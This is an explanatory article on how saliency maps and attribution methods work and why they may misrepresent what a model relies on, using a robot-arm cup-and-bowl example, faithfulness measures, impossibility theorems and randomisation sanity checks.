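# Testing whether saliency maps show what a model relies on, and why it matters for camera-driven robots

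## What a saliency map shows and what "relevant" can mean

A saliency map is a heatmap over the input of a machine-learning model that scores how much each part of the input supposedly matters to the model's output. On a photograph, it usually appears as a coloured overlay, bright where the scores are high. Dozens of procedures, called attribution methods, can compute these scores. Developers use the maps to debug image classifiers, and a medical system can use one to show a doctor which part of a scan led to its result. Robotics researchers also use them to find out which objects in a camera image determine what a robot does. All of these uses depend on the map being right about the model, but a map can look sensible even when it is wrong.

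### A cup, a bowl and two policies

Suppose, as Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues do in *CIVIL* (2025), that a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup. The person guides the arm through the motion several times while a camera records the kitchen counter, and in every demonstration a bowl stands just to the left of the cup. The arm then learns by imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions. Dai and colleagues write the training data as a set $D$ of triples, each holding the arm's own state $x$ (its joint angles, for instance), the camera image $y$ and the demonstrated action $u$. The aim of training is then

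$$\pi_\theta(x,y)=u \quad \text{for every } (x,y,u)\in D,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy $\pi$. The policy may be a small network for a single task. It may also be a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs robot actions.

The equation constrains the policy only on the recorded scenes. If we reduce each image to two numbers, the positions $c$ of the cup and $b$ of the bowl along the counter in centimetres, then $b=c-10$ in every demonstration. A policy that sends the gripper to $c$, to $b+10$, or to a blend $a\,c+(1-a)(b+10)$ for any value of $a$ fits the data perfectly. More demonstrations of the same kind do not narrow the choice.

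If somebody moves the bowl, the cup policy still reaches the cup, but the bowl policy sends the gripper to a spot 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl's new position. Dai and colleagues encountered this failure, known as causal confusion, when they applied existing imitation-learning methods to the coffee task. A robot could learn to focus on the bowl and then be unable to make coffee once the bowl was gone. If an attribution method highlighted the cup for both policies, its map would be correct only for the cup policy, and an engineer who relied on it would approve a robot that fails when someone moves the bowl.

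### Three meanings of "relevant"

If we say that such a map shows the "relevant" object, "relevant" can mean three different things. A feature can influence the model's output, so that changing only that feature changes what the model does. It can predict the right answer in the data, as the bowl's position predicts the right grasp in every recorded scene. It can also be a reason for the right answer in the world, as when the person reached to that spot because the cup was there.

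| Relation | Cup policy | Bowl policy |
|---|---|---|
| Influences the policy's output | cup | bowl |
| Predicts the right action in the demonstrations | cup and bowl | cup and bowl |
| Is a reason for the right action | cup | cup |

The policies differ only in what influences their output, which is what a saliency map is supposed to show. Whether a feature predicts the right output depends on the dataset, and whether it is a reason for that output depends on the task, so anyone can know both without examining the model. The bowl is a coincidental cue, an input feature that accompanies the right output in the training data without being a reason for it.

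A map that marks the bowl could therefore mean either of two things. The policy may steer by the bowl, in which case the map is correct, the policy is unsound, and the remedy is to change the training, perhaps with demonstrations in which the bowl stands elsewhere. Or the policy may steer by the cup and the attribution method has marked the wrong object, in which case retraining the policy would be wasted effort. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either one from artefacts of altering the data. They turned instead to mathematical requirements on the method. Both faults occur together when the policy steers by the bowl but the map marks the cup. This is probably the most harmful case, because the map looks right and nobody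 investigates.

### Computing the maps

Attribution methods need some measure of the model's output, usually a single number $f(x)$ computed from an input $x$. For an image classifier, this is the score of one class, such as "dog". A robot's action has several components, so a researcher has to choose what to measure. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a study of policies that navigate by written instructions, holds the model's sequence of actions fixed for one map and measures how strongly the model supports that sequence. For another map, it alters parts of the input and measures how the actions, including turns, change. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), which studies agents that play Atari games, uses the q-value, an agent's estimate of how much reward an action will bring.

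#### Gradients

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score. The map is their absolute size:

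$$s_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would have a large effect on the output.

A gradient map measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the map assigns no relevance to the only feature, even though raising that feature from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

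A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. For a linear model with no constant term, these scores add up to the output, which makes them easier to read as each feature's contribution. The variant still fails where the model's output is flat, because the derivative there is zero. It also gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero, typically a black one, however much the model depends on that pixel being black.

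Integrated gradients are the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. They choose a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the network. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the method gives the feature its full credit of 1.

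The bowl policy, $f(c,b)=b+10$, is a linear model with two features, so the integral is easy to do by hand. Take a scene with the cup at 30 and the bowl at 20. As the baseline take another training scene, with the cup at 10 and the bowl at 0. Everywhere on the line between them the derivative of $f$ is 0 with respect to $c$ and 1 with respect to $b$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_c=(30-10)\times 0=0,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_b=(20-0)\times 1=20 .$$

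The policy outputs 30 in the scene and 10 in the baseline, and the map attributes the whole difference of 20 to the bowl. For the cup policy, $f(c,b)=c$, the same calculation attributes 20 to the cup and 0 to the bowl. The maps differ even though the two policies give the same output in every demonstration, because a derivative with respect to $b$ alone describes what the policy would do if the bowl moved and the cup stayed put, which never happens in the training scenes.

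The result also depends on the baseline. If the scene stays the same but the baseline has the cup at 10 and the bowl at 20, the bowl policy outputs 30 for both the scene and the baseline. Then $\mathrm{IG}_b=(20-20)\times 1=0$ and the map is blank, although the bowl alone steers the gripper. The arithmetic is correct, because integrated gradients divide up the difference between the two outputs, and here that difference is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes a similar point with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, each feature receives one half. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, the second feature receives everything, and both answers are valid for their own baselines.

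Grad-CAM uses gradients at a coarser level. A convolutional network, a standard type of image model, turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids whose cells respond to patterns in the corresponding part of the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to obtain one weight per map, and then add the maps together using those weights:

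$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and taking the maximum with zero discards regions that count against the class. In the paper's networks, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. The smooth blobs in published figures therefore contain much less spatial detail than they seem to, and a cup and a bowl that stand close together may share a cell.

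#### Hiding parts of the input

Another family of methods skips derivatives and changes the picture. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one region $p$ at a time and records the drop in the output:

$$s_p(x)=f(x)-f(x \text{ with region } p \text{ covered}).$$

A grey or black square is a conspicuous object, so *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) instead blurs a small area around each point. The modified frame is $I\odot(1-M)+\tilde I\odot M$, where $I$ is the original frame, $\tilde I$ is a blurred copy of it, $M$ is a soft-edged spot centred on the point, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The paper interprets the blur as adding uncertainty about what is in that area.

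Covering one region at a time can miss regions that a policy relies on. If a policy can locate its target from either the cup or the bowl, covering only one of them has no effect. Both objects therefore score zero, even though the policy needs to see at least one of them.

Averaging over random masks avoids this particular problem. Petsiuk and colleagues, in *RISE* (2018), cover the image with many random patterns and run the model on each masked version. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from a smoothing of the mask edges, the resulting score of pixel $i$ is the model's average output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible:

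$$s_i(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,\big|\,M_i=1\big].$$

Some random masks hide both the cup and the bowl, which lowers the model's output. Pixels on either object therefore get higher average scores than background pixels. Each map requires running the model many times.

Every method that hides part of an input must replace it with something, and the choice of replacement can change which meaning of "relevant" the map measures. Sarpong and Commey distinguish interventional replacement, which inserts reference values regardless of the rest of the input, from conditional replacement, which fills the gap with something likely in the data, given the parts still visible. Conditional replacement keeps the altered images realistic. But if the cup on the counter is hidden, the bowl is still visible at 20, so the procedure puts a cup back at 30. The cup policy's output does not change, and the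 cup scores zero. Hiding the bowl has no effect either, and the bowl policy gets the same scores. The procedure measures what each object's position predicts about the other's in the data. It cannot distinguish the policies because it never shows either one an unusual arrangement of the cup and bowl.

#### Attention weights

Most vision-language-action models are built on the transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches, small squares that it processes as one unit each. In every layer each patch gathers information from the other patches in proportions that the layer computes for the input at hand. These proportions are the attention weights, and plotting them gives a map at almost no cost. To combine the layers, a method known as attention rollout multiplies their weight matrices,

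$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big),$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information that each patch carries forward unchanged.

This formula does not include the output $f$. Attention weights record where information goes inside the model, and information can reach a patch without affecting the resulting action. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which different attention patterns led to the same or nearly the same predictions. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) gives a robotics example in which a vision-language-action model named $\pi_{0.5}$ closes a jar. The model's attention spread widely over background textures. A score based on interventions, which deliberately change one factor to see whether the output changes, highlighted the robot arm in the front camera and the gripper fingers and jar lid in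 the wrist camera. If the intervention score is right, the policy was sound and the attention map largely misrepresented what it relied on, though the paper also concludes that the policy still depended somewhat on its irrelevant surroundings.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a map shows what influences the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to matter. A map that highlights the cup is highly plausible for both kitchen policies but faithful for only one of them.

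Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers who study language models often confuse the two properties. They say human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

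This complicates a well-known result in favour of Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained people who saw explanations combining Grad-CAM with a finer-grained gradient map could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made identical predictions. An engineer would want to do something similar with the cup policy and the bowl policy. People may have succeeded because the maps are faithful and the stronger network uses better evidence. But they would also succeed if stronger networks tend to produce neater-looking maps, so the finding is better evidence that the maps are useful than that they are faithful.

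Scores based on human annotations have a related weakness. The pointing game, a popular example, checks whether the brightest pixel of a map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sarpong and Commey object that such scores mix plausibility with faithfulness, because a model may rely on something outside the box. For the bowl policy, a map whose brightest pixel always fell on the cup would get a perfect score despite being wrong about what the policy relies on.

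#### Several definitions of faithfulness

Researchers agree that faithfulness matters but not on how to measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", which nobody can observe directly, so researchers use substitute measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and calls this an open validation problem.

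Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight published measures into a common mathematical form and proved that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity treats the scores $\phi$ as predictions of how the output will respond to a change $I$ in the input, and takes the mean squared error of those predictions:

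$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the highest-scoring features are deleted, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when everything except those features is deleted, so a small fall is good. Other measures, such as the deletion and insertion scores for images, track the output as features are removed or restored one after another.

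Their proof uses a model with four on-or-off features whose output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each map's selection is its two highest-scoring features. Three maps of this output receive the following marks.

| Features the map selects | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency: fall when only these remain (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: fall when these go (higher is better) |
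|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map ranks first on one of the three measures. The map with zero infidelity predicts exactly how the output changes when any one feature is altered. It ranks last on the other two measures because they alter features in pairs, and the model responds differently to paired changes. The model isn't unusual, since switching a feature on never lowers its output.

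Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures are not noisy readings of one quantity. A bright region could mean that the output depends on the region, that the region alone would be enough to produce the output, or that the output would change by a particular amount. Which of these to test depends on what the map is for. Someone deciding whether a robot is safe to leave in a kitchen mostly needs to know whether the output depends on the region, since the worry is what happens when the bowl moves.

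Defining relevance as dependence still leaves open which changes to the input count as a fair test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that one assumption behind existing tests is that models that make the same decisions should get the same explanation. If "the same decisions" means the same outputs on every possible input, the cup policy and the bowl policy are different models and may have different maps. If it means the same outputs on the demonstrations, then under this assumption the hand-worked map above would be wrong, because it differs between the two policies.

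*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance. It also explicitly requires the interventions to produce inputs of a kind that training has prepared the model for. This condition is reasonable because a network's output on a bizarre image may reflect the image's strangeness more than the loss of whatever the experimenter removed. For the kitchen robot, however, only separating the bowl from the cup would show which object steers the gripper, and the condition excludes that test because the bowl never appears away from the cup in the demonstrations.

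## Mathematical limits on what a map can prove

With a suitable baseline, integrated gradients distinguished the cup policy from the bowl policy. An engineer would like to know that a method does this for every policy, which only a proof can establish, because a result on one network may not hold for the next. The best-known theorems about attribution instead give counterexamples, small models for which a method works exactly as designed but its map is still misleading.

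### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two measurements,

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,$$

where the disturbance $d$ is independent of $s$ and both average zero. The best model is $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, which returns $s$ exactly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use this example to explain suppressor variables. These are features, like $x_2$, that tell us nothing about the target on their own but help a model predict it by cancelling noise in another feature.

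When $s=1$ and $d=3$, the model receives 4 and 3 and outputs 1. Replacing $x_2$ with its average of 0 changes the output from 1 to 4, so the output depends on $x_2$.

SHAP, a popular attribution method, puts a number on this dependence using the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that comes with each feature. As with occlusion, something has to stand in for the features that are still hidden. If the stand-ins ignore the visible features, the score for a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the feature's weight times its distance from its average, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* If $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed with variance 1, four methods give these scores:

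| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients (baseline 0), or SHAP with independent stand-ins | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP with stand-ins that are likely given the visible features | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pattern method: covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the Pattern method gives $x_2$ a score of zero. Even with the more realistic stand-ins, $x_2$ gets a nonzero score because its value changes the expected output. Given only that $x_1$ is 4, the expected output is 2, and learning that $x_2$ is 3 lowers it to 1.

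Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard any credit to $x_2$ as an error. They propose that a method should score a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target, and they list gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP among the many methods that violate this rule. They worry about what people do with the maps. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees sex highlighted on the map may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

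The score for $x_2$ is correct on a faithfulness reading, however, because the model uses $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues question whether "using" is the right word, since in an example like this one the model's output does not respond to the disturbance. This is true when the disturbance itself changes: raising $d$ from 3 to 5 turns the inputs into 6 and 5, and the output stays at 1. But changing $x_2$ alone changes the output.

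A robot can encounter both kinds of change. One that has to pick up a white cup and leave a grey one might use the brightness of the bare wall to correct for the lighting. Dimming the lamp does no harm, because the wall and the cups darken together. But if somebody hangs a dark poster on the wall, the robot may take the wrong cup. An engineer would therefore want the saliency map to highlight the wall, even though the wall's brightness has no association with which cup is white.

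It is less clear what the engineer should then do about the wall. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a classifier that uses a watermark only to cancel noise, and argues that "correcting" it would be unnecessary and might make it worse. Attribution alone cannot distinguish this classifier from one that treats the watermark as evidence of the class. So a faithful map may mark something irrelevant to the task even when the model has no fault.

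The Pattern method avoids suppressors, but it can fail to show which object a policy steers by. In the kitchen demonstrations, the cup and the bowl always move together, so their positions have the same covariance with the gripper's target. The method would therefore give the cup and the bowl equal scores for both policies.

The proposed rule also works poorly for features that matter only in combination. Gjølbye and colleagues construct a problem in which the target is the sign of the product $s_1s_2$ and the features are $s_1+d$, $s_2-d$ and $d$. When $s_1$ is positive, the product is positive only half the time, so no single feature is associated with the target, although the first two carry the signals that determine it. Taken literally, the rule would forbid credit to all three. Gjølbye and colleagues' extension of the Pattern method credits the first two and not the third, but it needs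 training data similar to the input. They still call saliency maps "suggestive rather than definitive".

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that scoring features one at a time is not enough, and argue that scoring them jointly requires causal knowledge. In their example, both diabetes and a large breakfast raise a patient's blood glucose. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes. Recognizing this as absurd requires knowing what caused the reading, which the data alone do not show.

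Much of the dispute goes away once the question is specified. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes two questions, whether a feature predicts the target by itself and whether it adds to what the other features already tell us, and notes that no single score can answer both. The suppressor $x_2$ adds information even though it does not predict the target by itself. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between the model and the data. In a test with loan applications, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they chose the features using SHAP with independent stand-ins than with realistic ones. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and SHAP with realistic stand-ins found more of the 40 because it spreads credit to correlated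 genes that the model may not use. Someone checking a robot, like a loan applicant, needs to know how the particular model responds.

Haufe and colleagues also make a broader argument that holds even if one rejects their rule. Researchers usually invent an attribution method first and look for uses afterwards, without defining what a correct map would be. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method. Researchers would check the method first by proof and then on data with known answers, such as image benchmarks that contain suppressors. A developer who wants to prune unused inputs and a regulator who suspects discrimination would have different requirements and probably need different methods.

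### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a user who sees only the attribution scores can tell how the output changes if one feature moves within a given distance of its current value. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if the baseline is a whole dataset. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

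A model with one feature shows what goes wrong. Let

$$f(x)=4x-2.5x^2,$$

with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1.5 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of $+1.5$. A user might infer that increasing $x$ would increase the output. But the slope is $4-5x$, which is $-1$ at the input, and raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 1.375. The model $f(x)=1.5x$ also gets a score of $+1.5$, and there the inference would be right.

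No rule for reading the scores can distinguish the straight line from the curve, because their scores are identical. Suppose the user answers "increasing" with probability $p$ on seeing $+1.5$. The answer is correct with probability $p$ for the straight line and $1-p$ for the curve. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a coin or always gave the same answer.

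The general proof shows that such pairs of models always exist under three fairly mild conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either of the behaviours in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size are. One can then choose any behaviour near the input and any score, and find a model that has both. With one feature, one can keep the function as it is around $x=1$ and redraw it further away to give it the value at 0 that produces the desired score, so a function that is flat around the input can have a score of 100.

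Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by specificity, the chance of correctly accepting a hypothesis such as "the output ignores this feature", and sensitivity, the chance of correctly rejecting it. They take each at its worst over all the models that fit the description. For any way of reading the scores of a complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Guessing without looking at the map achieves equality in the bound. "No better than guessing" therefore describes the guarantee for the whole class of models, and it does not mean that half of all real maps mislead.

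The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the feature's weight, unless that distance is zero, as it was for the blank map of the bowl policy. The plain gradient is not complete and does not use a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is correct for questions about sufficiently small changes. In the example it gives $-1$, which has the right sign. Occlusion is not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover it either, but with a single feature it compares the input with its replacement in the same way and returns the same $+1.5$.

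As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. To learn whether the output rises when $x$ increases from 1, one can compute it at 1.1. To learn whether a watermark affects a classifier, one can vary the watermark's pixels many times and watch the output. The test's accuracy can be guaranteed if there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out an exhaustive search over the pixels of a camera image. But testing whether the gripper's target shifts when the bowl slides along the counter involves only one dimension, so a modest number of positions would be enough.

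*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a single ranking of features for a task, rather than a map of one model. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. For example, a ranking that stays the same for both the cup and bowl policies must be wrong about one of them. The theorem does not count against a map that changes with the policy.

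### Adding the same function to every class score

A third difficulty lies in the number that a map sets out to explain. An image classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

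Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images as cups or bowls, with a cup score of $2x_1$ and a bowl score of 0. The gradient of the cup score is $(2,0)$, so the map marks only the first pixel. Adding $g(x)=5x_2-2x_1$ to both scores changes the cup score to $5x_2$ and the bowl score to $5x_2-2x_1$. The difference between the scores is still $2x_1$, so the probabilities are unchanged for every image. But the gradient of the cup score is now $(0,5)$, so the map marks only the second pixel, which has no influence on the probabilities in either network.

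The argument applies to any map that explains a single class score before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret name the plain gradient and Grad-CAM among the methods that commonly do so, and integrated gradients and occlusion are equally affected if a researcher applies them to that score. The shift does not change maps of the probability or of the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. It also does not change a map of the difference between two class scores, because $g$ cancels. The argument does not apply to the cup and bowl policies, which output a position in centimetres without a softmax, but it does apply to a robot policy that chooses among discrete actions through a softmax.

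*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how this observation can become a practical problem, giving an example of a classifier altered so that its maps change but its outputs do not. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares gradients taken before and after the softmax and confirms that the shift changes only those taken before it.

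Switching to probabilities or the loss solves this problem, but some related ones remain. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient a lot. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. Gradients of the loss also shrink towards zero when a network is very confident, so small irregularities can dominate the map.

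Class-score gradients can be arbitrary, yet in ordinary networks they often trace the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a class score can double as a rough model of what images of that class look like, and that its gradient reflects this hidden model. To test this, they trained image classifiers while either improving or worsening the hidden model. Improving it gave cleaner gradient maps and worsening it gave noisier ones, although the network with the noisier maps was more accurate, at 74.9 against 72.2 per cent. If they are right, a gradient map may outline a dog partly because the network has learned what dogs look like, and not only because the outlined pixels separate dogs from other classes. The experiments show that the hidden model affects the maps, but they do not establish that it explains why gradients trace the object in ordinary networks.

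### From possible models to trained ones

All of these counterexamples use models chosen to make a point. Training might instead favour networks whose maps are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and took two steps towards checking it. They first considered curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time, which is better than chance but poor for such simple functions.

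They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether different methods could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image result is limited evidence against saliency maps because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed it alone. People who look at a saliency map usually want to know about an object or a region, and a method could fail on single pixels but still pick out the right object.

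The proofs therefore show that a map cannot be justified by the mathematical properties of the method that produced it. Completeness and linearity do not guarantee that a highlighted object influences the output as a user supposes, and even a correct gradient of a class score may reflect something that has no effect on the probabilities. But a counterexample does not show how often trained networks resemble it, so it cannot show that a particular robot policy's map is wrong.

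## Randomisation tests: does the map depend on the model?

The counterexamples don't show how attribution methods behave on trained networks. We can partly test this by erasing what a network has learned, computing the map again and checking whether it changes. If it doesn't, the original map cannot have depended on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two randomisation tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

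### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The first test starts from a trained network and its map for one image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then also randomised the next layer down, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomised it in 17 stages. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

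In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained the small networks until they reproduced the scrambled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned about digits, it should look different for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels.

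They compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. They calculated it with both signed and absolute scores. For photographs, they also measured visual resemblance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and with a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

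Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that gives much cleaner pictures, failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. In Selvaraju and colleagues' study, people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at guided Grad-CAM maps, but the fine detail in those maps came from guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results, because their maps kept the visible outline of the object even when the weights were random.

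Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a model nor training data. This output closely resembles some saliency maps. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, nearly all the edges lie on the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will find the edge picture convincing.

Convolution can produce this effect without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one convolutional filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. For example, if a row of six pixels has brightnesses 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1, and the filter computes −2 times each pixel plus 3 times its right-hand neighbour, the five responses are 6, 6, −9, 1 and 1. The network sets the −9 to zero. The derivatives of the total with respect to the four inner pixels are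 then 1, 3, −2 and 1. The two unusual values, 3 and −2, belong to the pixels on either side of the drop in brightness, although the filter's weights are arbitrary.

### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Most convolutional networks consist largely of units that output zero when their input is negative. An ordinary gradient passes back through such a unit only if its input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at these units.

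Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters, this extra step approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. Take a small piece of the image and write its pixel values as a vector $y$. A filter with random weights $w_i$ is active if $w_i\cdot y>0$, and it feeds into the class score through another random weight $v_i$. With $N$ filters and weights of standard deviation $c$, the piece contributes to the map in proportion to

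$$\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y>0}\max(0,v_i)\,w_i\;\approx\;N\,\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The active filters all point partly in the direction of the image patch $y$, and their other components average out. Guided backpropagation discards the negative $v_i$, so the sum keeps the shared direction, which is a copy of the patch. The plain gradient keeps all the $v_i$, which are negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise.

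In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because trained filters block plain areas such as sky. Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, another standard image classifier, and randomised the layers above them, which combine the features into a decision. The guided map stayed almost the same. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but barely affected the guided map.

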